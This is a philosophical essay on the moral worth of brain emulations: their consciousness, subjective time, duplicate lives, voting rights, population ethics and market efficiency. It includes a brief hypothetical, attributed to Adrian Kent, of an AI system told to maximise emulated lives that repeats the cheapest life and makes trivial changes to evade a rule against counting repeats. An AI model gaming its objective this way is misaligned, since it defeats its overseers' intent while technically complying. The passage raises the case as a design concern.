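The probability that an emulation is conscious may be the wrong basis for weighing its life. *Mind and Value*, a list of research questions from the Global Priorities Institute, treats it as unsettled whether moral standing requires consciousness. In *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that if getting what you want is good for you, there are good reasons to think that some beings with no capacity for consciousness have welfare. An unconscious emulation of Ana would still behave as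 though she wanted to finish her work and see her friends. If such behaviour is enough for having desires, she might have a claim on us even if we were certain that she felt nothing.

### Fast lives and slow lives

If emulations are conscious, a worker running at a thousand times human speed lives about 2.7 subjective years in a calendar day, while a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed lives under nine subjective hours in a calendar year. Each is one person, but it isn't obvious that running the retiree for a calendar year does as much good as running the worker for the same time.

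In Ana's case, a computer that runs her at human speed costs $1,000 a year, and the cost is proportional to speed. A donor has $1 million to spend this year on giving emulations pleasant lives.

| What the donor runs | People | Calendar years lived | Subjective years lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 emulations at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
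| A million emulations at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the donor counts people or calendar time, the slow emulations are a thousand times better value than the ones at human speed. Slowing them further would be better still, even to the point of having a billion people who each experienced half a minute a year, which seems a silly way to do good. If the donor counts subjective time, all three options are equally good value. The number of people still matters for other questions, such as how many would have a complaint if somebody deleted them all.

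Shulman and Bostrom therefore measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective time. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) grants that this is intuitive but objects that nobody has explained what subjective time is in a way that shows why it would matter. It can't be how long people believe something lasted, because someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five was still in pain for six. It must be how long the pain feels, and Mogensen examines two theories of what that means.

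On the cognitivist theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took about five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse just because your other thoughts speed up while you feel it.

On the quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Mogensen asks why dividing the same pain into more frames would make it worse. Perhaps there are unconscious gaps between the frames, and a faster mind has shorter gaps. The pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time, which is the measure he favours anyway. The effect would also be limited. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 90, closing the gaps completely would make the pain ten times worse,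 far less than a thousand times worse.

Many people resist this conclusion because of a thought experiment. Probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After she dies, engineers use the recordings to run her life twice more, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Both runs feel exactly the same from the inside, so surely one is as good for her as the other. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* states the principle behind this: if you can't tell from the inside which of two minds you are, the two deserve equal moral weight.

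Mogensen replies by imagining two very simple minds, alike except that one exists for one second and the other for two. Each feels one constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. Every instant of the longer pain is just like an instant of the shorter one, so neither mind could tell whether it was the one that lasted longer, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

That example is persuasive about a continuous pain, but an emulation runs in steps. A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the wait between steps and doesn't slow the signals inside it. The reader thought the wait mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. A thousand slow retirees might take turns on one computer, each paused 99.9% of the time, and it would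 be strange to count the pauses as part of anyone's pleasure. So subjective time seems the better measure for slow emulations. Mogensen's doubts are more convincing as an objection to multiplying a fast emulation's pain by a thousand, since her hardware may be busy for the whole hour, as a brain is.

His argument is also mainly about feelings. A fast emulation could write a thousand years' worth of novels in one calendar year, and on an objective-list theory that achievement would presumably count in full, however we weighed her feelings.

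Someone unsure which measure is right might again weight each by its probability, but this creates a new problem, because the answer depends on whose hour is used as the unit. In the summary, Mogensen gives a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Suppose a human philosopher thinks there is a 20% chance that subjective time is the right measure for emulations, and an 80% chance that calendar time is. If she takes an hour of human life as one unit, an hour of a fast emulation's life is worth either 1,000 units or one, for an average of about 201. An emulated philosopher with the same doubts takes an hour of her own life as one unit. For her, a human's hour is worth either a thousandth of a unit or one, for an average of about 0.8. The human therefore concludes that a fast emulation matters about 200 times as much as a human, while the emulation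 concludes that it matters about 1.25 times as much, even though they agree on every fact and every probability.

### A thousand identical hours

An engineer saves a copy of Ana at the start of her afternoon off and runs it for an hour in a virtual garden. He runs the same hour on 999 other computers, with the same birds singing at the same moments. Nothing in the simulation is random, so all thousand Anas have the same thoughts at the same time. Has the engineer produced a thousand hours of enjoyment, or only one?

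Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that a thousand brains in identical states have a thousand experiences. If identical experiences merged into one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already. On the merging view, nobody could then cause pain or pleasure, because any experience we tried to create would already exist. Your own brain might also stop producing experience tonight, if it entered a series of states that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been through.

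Bostrom then considers how one mind could become two. If someone split every wire and component of Ana's computer lengthwise and slid insulation into the cuts, it would become two complete computers running the same program. Her experience would feel the same throughout, but by the end there would be two streams of it. He thinks the second stream arises when the two halves can respond separately to different inputs. If the insulation leaks, they can do this only to a degree, so Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience can be a fraction. An unreliable computer that happened to run Ana's program correctly might likewise produce 0.85 of a mind. Fractional quantities also leave a gap in Chalmers's argument. As the surgeons replaced Ana's neurons, her experience might shrink in quantity while its quality stayed the same, and then she wouldn't be wrong about how the sunset looked.

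Even if running the same emulation a thousand times produces a thousand experiences, they may not be a thousand times as valuable as one. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines a group of dying 21-year-olds, with just enough time left to scan their brains. We can give each of them an emulated life, or we can scan only Alice and run the same emulated life repeatedly. The emulations are sealed off from the rest of the world, so the only reason to run them is that their lives are good in themselves. If the value of lives adds up, we should choose Alice, because one scan takes fewer resources than many. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He calls the view that repeats are worth less "replication inferiority", and the view that they are worth nothing "replication futility". He thinks Parfit leaned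 towards futility, because Parfit held that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years to be lived.

If exact copies of a life count for less, nearly identical lives must too. When one copy of Alice briefly sees a single dot in a slightly different shade, her life can hardly jump from worthless to fully valuable. Somebody therefore has to decide how different two lives must be for both to count fully. Kent imagines an AI system that tries to create as many emulated human lives as possible. It would find the life that took the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere, and if we told it not to count exact repeats, it would make trivial changes. To prevent that, we would need a numerical measure of how different two lives are. Kent worries that people would use such a measure to belittle groups they disliked, and suggests that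 any sensible one would treat all present-day humans as infinitely far apart.

An emulation's life might count for less than a human's because it may nearly repeat many others. Most workers in Hanson's economy belong to about 1,000 copy families, and two copies of the same worker who have spent an hour on different tax returns are more alike than any two humans have ever been. If near-repeats count for much less than distinct lives, a trillion emulations might be worth no more than a far smaller number of varied lives.

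What an hour is worth to the Ana who lives it differs from what it adds to the world. Each Ana enjoys the garden as much as she would if she were the only one there. The thousandth hour adds less to the world because it contains no thought or feeling that the other 999 lacked, so it makes sense to prefer a thousand different people if running them takes the same resources. But wanting variety as well as happiness doesn't make the repeated hours worthless. If the engineer had put Ana in a torture chamber instead, hardly anyone would excuse the other 999 runs on the grounds that they added nothing new.

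### Minds with stronger claims than ours

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gains so much from everything it consumes that, under utilitarianism, we ought to sacrifice ourselves to feed it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be like this, and propose two more neutral terms. A "super-beneficiary" gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Some philosophers deny that anything could have a higher moral status than a human.

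A faithful emulation of Ana wouldn't be a super-patient, because she would have the same mind as before. But she could easily be a super-beneficiary, because running her would take few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten emulations for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Engineers who altered her could go further. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us pains that are more intense than our pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designed mind might feel pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, it would be even easier to increase it by giving a mind a desire that is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

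A simple utilitarian would have to conclude that we should hand everything over to such minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. People who reject utilitarianism might still accept an equal basic income for everyone, but that would also be a serious problem for humans. Suppose a world government has $80 trillion a year to share among eight billion humans, or $10,000 each. If a trillion emulations have an equal claim, everyone gets about $79 a year. A human would starve on that, although it could pay for an emulation to run at human speed for a month.

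Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could also do very well, because the economy would be much larger. If it doubled every month, then after fourteen months 0.01% of its output would exceed today's entire world output. The compromise is also a sensible hedge against being wrong about consciousness, since the world would still contain some minds we know can feel.

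It is hard to justify the humans' share once the deal is in force, when every dollar would do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom accept that two beings with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They point out that very different kinds of mind may deserve different treatment, but emulations are too much like us for this to justify the humans' share. Instead, they compare humans to other expensive minorities that most people think it acceptable to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also consider designing new minds to approve of the arrangement, which would make it more stable but raises Bales's objection to willing servants.

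### Votes for copies

If each emulation had one vote, a trillion of them would have over 99% of the votes and would control taxes and property law. They could end the compromise at the next election. Rich candidates could also buy elections by running copies that would vote for them. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, an hour costs about 11 cents, so a candidate could add 50 million loyal voters on polling day for less than $6 million.

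Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would surely change our constitutions to stop people from winning elections this way, so it needn't be discriminatory to make the same change for emulations. One of their suggestions is to make anyone who copies herself share her voting power with her copies. Ana and 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote each. That seems fair enough for short-term copies, who agree with her about nearly everything, but much less fair to a copy who left ten years ago and has her own friends and politics. If a trillion emulations belonged to 1,000 copy families, and each family had to share a single vote, they would have 1,000 votes between them and would live under laws made by eight billion humans.

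A copy could get a full vote of her own after living apart from her original for, say, 18 years, but the effect of this rule depends on whether the years are subjective or calendar years. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in six and a half days if they are subjective, but would have to wait 18,000 years of her own life if they are calendar years. Counting calendar years would also let a candidate keep a million supporters running at a thousandth of human speed for $1 million a year. They would all qualify after 18 calendar years, having experienced less than a week apart from their originals.

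## Could a vast number of poorer lives make the world better?

In an online discussion of Stuart Armstrong's objections, a reader asked Hanson whether we should work towards the emulation future or avoid it. Hanson replied that it depends on the alternative. When the reader suggested life now, Hanson compared humanity continuing without emulations to a future in which they arrive as he expects. He said their arrival would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and those humans would live about as well as before. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. Armstrong had already told him that he preferred better lives to more lives.

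Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose we can put a number on how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, so that lives above 0 are worth living and lives below 0 are not. In World A there are no emulations, and ten billion humans live at 50. In World B the same humans have grown rich on their savings and live at 60, alongside a trillion emulations who live at 5. (The 5 is only an assumption, since an emulation's welfare would depend on its hours, its rights and what welfare is. Each emulation also counts as one person here, whatever its speed and however many copies it has.)

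### Comparing the two worlds

Greaves's *Population axiology* gives formulas for the main ways of ranking such worlds. In the table, *n* is the number of people in billions and *w* is their average welfare.

| View | Value of a world | World A | World B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *n* × *w* | 500 | 5,600 | B |
| Average | *w* | 50 | about 5.5 | A |
| Critical-level, with the level at 3 | *n* × (*w* − 3) | 470 | 2,570 | B |
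| Critical-level, with the level at 10 | *n* × (*w* − 10) | 400 | −4,500 | A |
| Variable-value | *w* × *g*(*n*), where *g* levels off | 417 | 264 | A |
| Person-affecting | Welfare of people who exist in both worlds | Humans at 50 | Humans at 60 | B |

On the total view, B is about eleven times as good as A, and nearly all of its value comes from the emulations. On the average view, B is far worse, even though the humans are better off in B and the emulations have lives worth living.

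The average view has other odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a world where one person lives a life of constant torture. On the average view, adding millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder would improve that world. Greaves defines these rankings over everyone who ever lives, so the average should also include the roughly 100 billion humans who are already dead. If their lives averaged 1, A would still have the higher average, at about 5.5 to B's 5.1. If their lives averaged 0.5, B's average would be higher, at 5.1 to A's 5.0. So on the average view, we can't tell whether emulations would improve the world without knowing how good medieval peasants' lives were. Hanson and Armstrong argued about those peasants, but neither thought the value of the future depended on the answer.

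On a critical-level view, an added life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed positive level. Going from A to B adds a trillion people and 5,100 billion units of welfare. That is 5.1 for each new person, slightly more than an emulation's own welfare because the humans gain too. B is therefore better only if the critical level is below 5.1. On the total view, a mistake about which lives are worth living would have the same effect. If 5.1 is really the point at which a life becomes worth living, every figure drops by 5.1 and the two worlds tie. Researchers' estimates of that point range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a ten-point scale, so even someone who is sure of the total view can't be sure that B is better.

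A high critical level rules out B, but it can also favor adding people in torment over adding happier people. With the level at 10, adding a trillion people at 5 makes the world worse by 5,000 billion. Adding 40 billion people in torment, at −100, makes it worse by only 4,400 billion, so if we had to add one group, we ought to add the people in torment. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and the average view also implies it.

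Variable-value views are a compromise in which an extra life matters less when there are already many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Noah, who had a much stronger duty to have children after the Flood than we have today. The table uses *g*(*n*) = 50*n* / (*n* + 50), which never rises above 50. However many people live at 5, their lives can't be worth more than 250 in total, so they can't outweigh World A. But if we replace both 50s with 100s, World B scores higher, at about 505 to 455, and it is hard to see how we could decide which number is right.

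Armstrong's remark fits several of these views, but it isn't much of an objection to B, since the humans in B have better lives. It works better as an argument for a third world with fewer, richer emulations. Suppose there were 100 billion emulations at 50 instead of a trillion at 5, with the humans still at 60. The total would be 5,600 billion, the same as in B, and the average would be about 51, which is higher than in A. That world is at least as good as B on every view in the table. The total view conflicts with Armstrong's preference only when extra resources add less and less welfare for people who already have a lot. If ten times the pay raised an emulation's welfare only from 5 to 20, the smaller group's total welfare would be 2,000 billion, compared with 5,000 billion for the larger group, and a supporter of the total view would prefer the larger group.

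### If the humans die out

World C has the same trillion emulations at 5, but no humans. Its total is 5,000 billion, so on the total view it is worse than B but still ten times as good as A. The loss of humanity cancels about 12% of the gain from A to B. (Hanson's own ratings implied about 3%, as we would expect if he had more or happier emulations in mind.) On the average view, C is worse than both. On a critical-level view, C beats A only if the level is below about 4.5, so anyone who puts the level between 4.5 and 5.1 would prefer B to A, but A to C.

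The case for C also depends more than the case for B on how much emulations count. The humans in B are better off than in A, so B would be better on the total view even if the emulations counted for almost nothing. In C, the emulations have to make up for the 500 billion units of welfare that the humans would have had in A. If near-copies counted for less than a tenth as much as distinct lives, as they might on the view that Kent calls replication inferiority, C would be worse than A even on the total view.

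On a person-affecting view, whether C is worse than A depends on how the humans die out. If somebody kills ten billion living people, C is far worse for them than A, and the happiness of the emulations who replace them doesn't make up for that. But suppose people gradually stop having children, and the ten billion humans in A are the ones who would have been born later. Then A and C have nobody in common, so C isn't worse for anyone. A strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to prefer A, and wouldn't even if everyone in A were blissful and everyone in C were in agony.

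So someone can consistently welcome emulations as an addition to humanity and oppose them as a replacement for it. Approving of B because it leaves nobody worse off does not yet give them a reason to approve of C. Hanson's "That sounds good to me" was about addition, and of the views in the table, only the total view supports extending his answer to replacement without further conditions.

### Are new people worth adding for their own sake?

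Many people find the person-affecting view attractive because they agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". This neutrality is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose that adding an emulation with a welfare of 5 leaves the world as good as before, and so does adding the same emulation with a welfare of 40. Then the two results must be equally good, even though the emulation is better off in the second. Greaves credits this argument to the philosopher John Broome.

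If we instead count only people who will exist whatever we do, an option that nobody takes can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a law would shorten emulations' working hours, raising the welfare of all trillion of them from 5 to 40. It would also cost the humans some investment income, lowering their welfare from 60 to 59. If the emulations will exist in any case, they count, and the law is clearly a good idea. But if we could also decide not to make any emulations, their existence depends on our choice. Then only the humans count, and the law is a mistake because it makes them worse off. A firm could justify long hours in the same way, by pointing out that it could have chosen not to make its workers.

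A more promising version measures each person's complaint by how far they fall short of the best life they could have had. If the law is possible, each emulation in B has a complaint of 35, for a total of 35,000 billion. The humans in A have a complaint of ten each, since they could have been at 60, and in the world with the law they have a complaint of one each. So the world with the law is best and B is worst. If the law is impossible, nobody in B has any complaint, and B is better than A. This is close to what Armstrong seems to want, and it explains why someone might resent cheap, overworked emulations while having nothing against emulations as such. The drawback is that B can become worse than A merely because something better than both was possible, even though everyone in B has a life worth living.

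It also has trouble when different choices lead to different people, as choices about whom to scan always do. An employer might choose between an accountant whose copies would live at 5 and one whose copies would live at 40. Either way, the resulting copies couldn't have had better lives, because other people would have existed instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem and thought that choosing the second accountant was still better, just as if the same people had gained. The simplest theory that gives this result is the total view.

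### The repugnant conclusion

If we add up welfare, however, a large enough gain in numbers can make up for any loss of quality. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion. Just over ten trillion people at 0.1, with lives barely worth living, have a higher total. Parfit named this result the repugnant conclusion. He also found an argument for it that doesn't start from the total view, and we can show how it works using only the worlds above.

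Everyone in A is better off in B, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how B could be worse. We can then imagine sharing B's welfare equally, with the total growing slightly in the process, so that all 1,010 billion people live at 5.6. This equal world has a higher total and a higher average than B, and no inequality, so it seems better than B. If it is better than B, and B is better than A, then it is also better than A. Each step looked like an improvement, yet humans who would have lived at 50 now live at 5.6. If we keep adding people and levelling, we can bring everyone's welfare as close to 0 as we like.

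In practice, someone might take the first step because it leaves humans no worse off, and then find it hard to refuse the second. If a trillion emulations have an equal claim to the world's income, a fair-minded government has a reason to equalize incomes. The equal basic income that would leave everyone with about $79 a year is an example of this second step.

Parfit tried to avoid the conclusion that enough poorer lives would make the world better by arguing that some goods are better than any amount of others. He imagined that at each step towards that world we lose one of the best things in life, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. No quantity of muzak, he suggested, would make up for Mozart. Arrhenius replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by ordering days from the best to the dullest, with each worse than the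 one before by only something like a pinprick in the thumb. If enough of the best days are worth more than any number of the dullest, then somewhere in the sequence enough days of one kind must be worth more than any number of days that are worse by only about a pinprick. Parfit's suggestion also fits emulations rather badly, because an emulation could listen to Mozart whenever it had a free hour. It would mostly lack free hours and a choice about how to spend its life.

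### No ranking avoids every bad result

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no formula for comparing populations, however clever, can meet all five of a set of conditions that each sound very modest.

| Condition, in plain terms | Views that break it |
|---|---|
| If two worlds have equally many people, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better | Views on which we can't compare worlds with different people in them |
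| If enough people would fall from excellent lives to barely good ones, a slight gain for one other person can't make up for it | Views that always put the worst-off person first |
| It is no loss to lower one well-off person slightly if enough people further down rise to the same level | Views that give most weight to the best-off |
| There is some amount of misery that it is never better to add than people whose lives are worth living | Average, critical-level and variable-value views |
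| There is some number of excellent lives that are at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones | The total view |

The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that avoids the repugnant conclusion but violates the third condition, which sounds especially hard to reject. The formula counts the best-off person's welfare in full, the next person's slightly less, and so on. In World B, it would count it as an improvement to take welfare from a struggling emulation and give it to a rich human. Sider offered the formula only to show that one like it was possible.

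The last condition is weaker than a ban on the repugnant conclusion. Someone might accept that a huge number of barely good lives could outweigh ten billion excellent ones, but deny that they could do so if a large group of people in torment existed alongside them. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the total view implies it too. Greaves notes that every theorem of this kind published so far includes a condition against the repugnant conclusion or a close relative of it, and that the total view meets all the other conditions. We can therefore escape all the theorems by accepting the repugnant conclusion and its relatives.

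Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) gives four lines of argument for it and argues that its opponents rely on a bare intuition, which several biases may distort. For example, we are bad at grasping very large numbers. When we picture the two populations, we may imagine ourselves among them and prefer to have one of the excellent lives. We may also hear "barely worth living" and think of a life that is actually bad.

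Twenty-nine researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that trying to avoid the conclusion gets too much attention. They didn't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons for agreeing differed. They also point out that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible.

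One reason they list is that the enormous population may never be possible, so theories that disagree about it may still agree about every real decision. That is reassuring for policy on human birth rates, but emulations would be cheap enough to copy that a trillion modest lives could be a real option. The views in the first table would then recommend different policies.

The statement means that someone who rejects C has to do more than call it "repugnant". In particular, they have to say which of the other four conditions they would give up. The statement doesn't show that C is better than A.

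### What most people think

Psychologists have asked members of the public about cases like those in these theorems. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who were recruited online and mostly American.

In two of the experiments, participants rated how much better or worse adding one person would make a world. They thought an extremely happy person would improve it about as much as an extremely unhappy person would worsen it, so most of them weren't neutral about creating happy people. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in this result because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

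It also doesn't quite fit Hanson's case. The world in those experiments was either empty or full of people whose happiness was exactly 0, so a happy newcomer always raised the average or, in the empty world, set it. The emulations in World B have lives worth living but are much worse off than the people already there. Caviola and colleagues say their results don't show how people would judge an addition like that.

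Another experiment tested a case closer to World C. Participants chose between two civilisations, only one of which could exist, on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller) to 7 (definitely the larger). The smaller civilisation always had 1,000 people with a happiness level of 100, the highest imaginable.

| Larger civilisation | Quick answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
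| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| A billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People will accept lower average happiness for a larger population, but only to a point. A billion people at 50 have 500,000 times as much total happiness as a thousand at 100, yet participants on average still leaned towards the thousand. If they feel the same way about emulations, they would presumably dislike C a good deal, since its inhabitants are at 5. Reflection moved participants towards the total view, but not all the way.

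Participants sometimes made strange judgments about averages. In one experiment, they thought it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world as long as this raised its average happiness. In another, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million people for the ideal size of a happy civilisation with no shortage of planets or resources.

It isn't clear how much weight these answers deserve. In the experiment in the table, the researchers excluded 159 of their 622 recruits for misunderstanding what 0 on the happiness scale meant. Most of those excluded thought that a person at 0 would be extremely unhappy. Huemer suspects people of making the same mistake about lives barely worth living, so this gives his suspicion some support. But the people who understood the scale still leaned towards the smaller, happier civilisation.

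### How much suffering would change the verdict?

By assumption, every emulation in World B has a life that is at least modestly good. But in a population of a trillion, some lives would surely go very badly, if only through mind theft or illegal slavery. If some emulations live at −100, in constant torment, each of them lowers B's total by 105 units compared with a life at 5. B would otherwise be ahead of A by 5,100 billion units, so on the total view A becomes the better world once about 49 billion emulations, or 4.9% of them, live in torment.

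This is much less than half, but still nearly five times the human population of World A. If 0.3% of emulations were slaves, as Hanson estimates for people today, and all three billion of them lived at −100, B's total would fall only from 5,600 billion to 5,285 billion. The total view faces the same problem with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and here the problem arises with numbers that could plausibly occur.

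Many people think that suffering matters more than happiness. In one of Caviola's experiments, the happy people in a population felt as though they were falling in love, and the unhappy ones felt as though they were being tortured. Participants thought it better for the population to exist only if at least about 75% of its people were happy. That implies that they gave suffering three times as much weight as happiness, though part of the difference may just reflect torture being more intense than love. When the researchers made both feelings mild and told participants that they were equally intense, the figure fell to about 62%, which implies a weight of roughly one and a half. The most common answer was 51%, so many people gave suffering no extra weight. People apparently want a much higher share of happy lives when the choice is whether to create a whole new world. According to the Center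 for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people asked whether they would push a button to create one wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one.

If suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness, A is better when more than 5,100 / (5 + 100*k*) billion emulations are in torment.

| Weight on suffering | Tormented emulations at which A becomes better | Share of all emulations |
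|---|---|---|
| 1 (the total view) | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 33 billion | 3.3% |
| 3 | 17 billion | 1.7% |
| 17 | 3 billion | 0.3% |
| 100 | 510 million | 0.05% |

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes views that go further. On one, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so a single tormented emulation is enough to make B worse than A. But World A is unrealistic because it has nobody in torment, while the actual world has a great many people who are. Someone who holds this view should ask which future would contain less torment. An emulation economy might cure painful diseases, but it would also make it possible to run the same torture a million times.

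On another view, which has roots in Epicurus and Buddhism, happiness is only the absence of suffering. A worker absorbed in her task and untroubled by craving, like the contented accountant Ana, is already as well off as she could be. But creating her does no good, because she wouldn't have suffered if she had never existed. Ajantaival (2022) argues that views of this kind avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since happiness has no independent value that could outweigh the misery. But they also imply that even a perfectly happy world is no better than an empty one, which is a serious drawback.

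Nobody would know the share of bad lives in advance. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), in *Population ethics under risk*, point out that most policy choices that affect population size are made under uncertainty, which population ethicists have studied much less than choices between known populations. Suppose we aren't sure whether the trillion emulations would all live at 5 or all at −5. Someone who maximised the expected total would choose B over A if the chance of the bad outcome was below 51%. If they gave suffering three times as much weight, they would choose B only if that chance was below about 25%.

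## Does winning in competition show that a future is good?

An emulation economy could arise without anyone choosing it, but many people would be getting what they paid for. A hospital that rents a copied surgeon for an hour values that hour of work more than the money it pays. No one would copy surgeons unless people wanted surgery. A competitive outcome therefore reflects more information about what people want than any committee could collect. Anyone who proposes to prevent it needs a good reason to prefer their own judgement.

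History gives this view some support. In 1800 more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. Vaccination campaigns and sewers caused a lot of this decline, but much of it came from competition between farmers and between manufacturers. People at the time often thought the new way of life was a disaster. English weavers who smashed power looms in 1812 had good reason to from their own point of view, yet their descendants ate better and lived much longer. It would have been a terrible mistake for a government to stop industry for the weavers' sake.

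Whether we should also trust the next change depends on why markets benefited people in the past and whether those reasons would still hold.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The first welfare theorem in economics is a formal version of the case for markets. Suppose people can trade everything they care about, nobody is big enough to set prices, and nobody affects anyone else except through trade. Then the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

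Efficiency is a modest standard. An outcome can be efficient even if one person owns nearly everything and everyone else is starving, because feeding them would leave the owner with less. Markets also respond to wishes in proportion to the money behind them. A human whose savings have grown to $17 billion can outbid a hundred million copies of Ana, the accountant, if each has only $100 a year to spare after paying for her computer.

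A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes a fixed list of people with fixed preferences and describes how well trade serves them. In an emulation economy, competition would decide who is on the list. An employer fills a job by making a worker, and can choose which mind to copy based on what that mind will tolerate. If emulations like long hours because firms copied only people who like long hours, the market hasn't satisfied the people who wanted shorter ones, because those people were never copied.

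### Is one more copy an improvement?

In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) extend the idea of efficiency to economies where people decide how many others will exist. Their earlier version of the paper (2004) uses two situations to show why this is difficult. In the first, two people consume one unit each. In the second, only one person exists and consumes two units. The usual test is whether each person is better or worse off, but one of the two people doesn't exist in the second situation, so there is nothing to compare for that person.

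"Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth" proposes two criteria, which differ in whose welfare they count. Under both, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one of the people counted better off and none of them worse off, and a situation is efficient if no possible change would be an improvement. P-efficiency counts all potential people, including those who are never born, so it requires a value for not existing. The obvious choice is 0. A-efficiency counts only people who would be alive with or without the change.

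Golosov and his co-authors were thinking of parents and children, but we can apply the criteria to Ana and her copies. Suppose she can make up to two copies. The first takes on clients whom Ana would otherwise turn away, and the second competes with her for work. The numbers are levels of welfare.

| Copies made | Ana | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Never exists | Never exists |
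| One | 55 | 5 | Never exists |
| Two | 48 | 5 | 5 |

Making the first copy is an improvement on both criteria, but they give different results for the second. For A-efficiency, we compare only Ana and the first copy. Ana would lose seven points by making the second copy, and the first copy wouldn't be affected, so Ana should stop at one. For P-efficiency, we also include the second copy, who would lose her five points if Ana stopped at one. Neither option is an improvement on the other, so both are efficient.

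Golosov and colleagues show fairly generally that a smaller population can never be a P-improvement on a larger one if the people who would disappear have lives better than not existing, and if unborn people have no stake in how others fare. So an economy of a trillion modestly happy emulations is not P-inefficient merely because it has too many people. But this is only weak support for such an economy, since a much smaller population might also be P-efficient, and the criterion doesn't rank the two.

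If the copies would instead be miserable, at −5 rather than 5, making two would be P-inefficient, because stopping at one would be better for Ana and would spare the second copy. Making one copy and making none would both be P-efficient. The A-efficient choice would still be one copy, because Ana gains from it and the copy's misery isn't counted, since she doesn't exist in the alternative. By this standard, creating someone with a terrible life is an improvement whenever the people who exist anyway profit from it.

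A-efficiency has harsh results even for ordinary families. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, studied families whose members care only about a limited number of later generations. If we identify potential children by their birth order, A-efficiency requires the youngest in every family to live on almost nothing, because most of their resources go to benefit the founder. The equivalent among emulations would be a late copy who hands nearly everything she earns to the original. Pérez-Nievas and his co-authors take this as a reason to prefer forms of P-efficiency in which the value we give to not being born depends on how well the person's living siblings are doing.

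### When would the market get the numbers right?

Golosov and his co-authors also prove a version of the welfare theorem. A competitive economy is efficient, on either criterion, if each family acts in its members' joint interest and families affect each other only through the market.

Falling wages don't break the second condition, even though every new accountant lowers the pay of all the others. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) explain why in slides for a talk on the paper. If you work longer hours, you also push down wages slightly, but economists don't call that inefficient, because employers gain what other workers lose. So Ana's pay could fall from $100,000 to $1,100 in an efficient economy.

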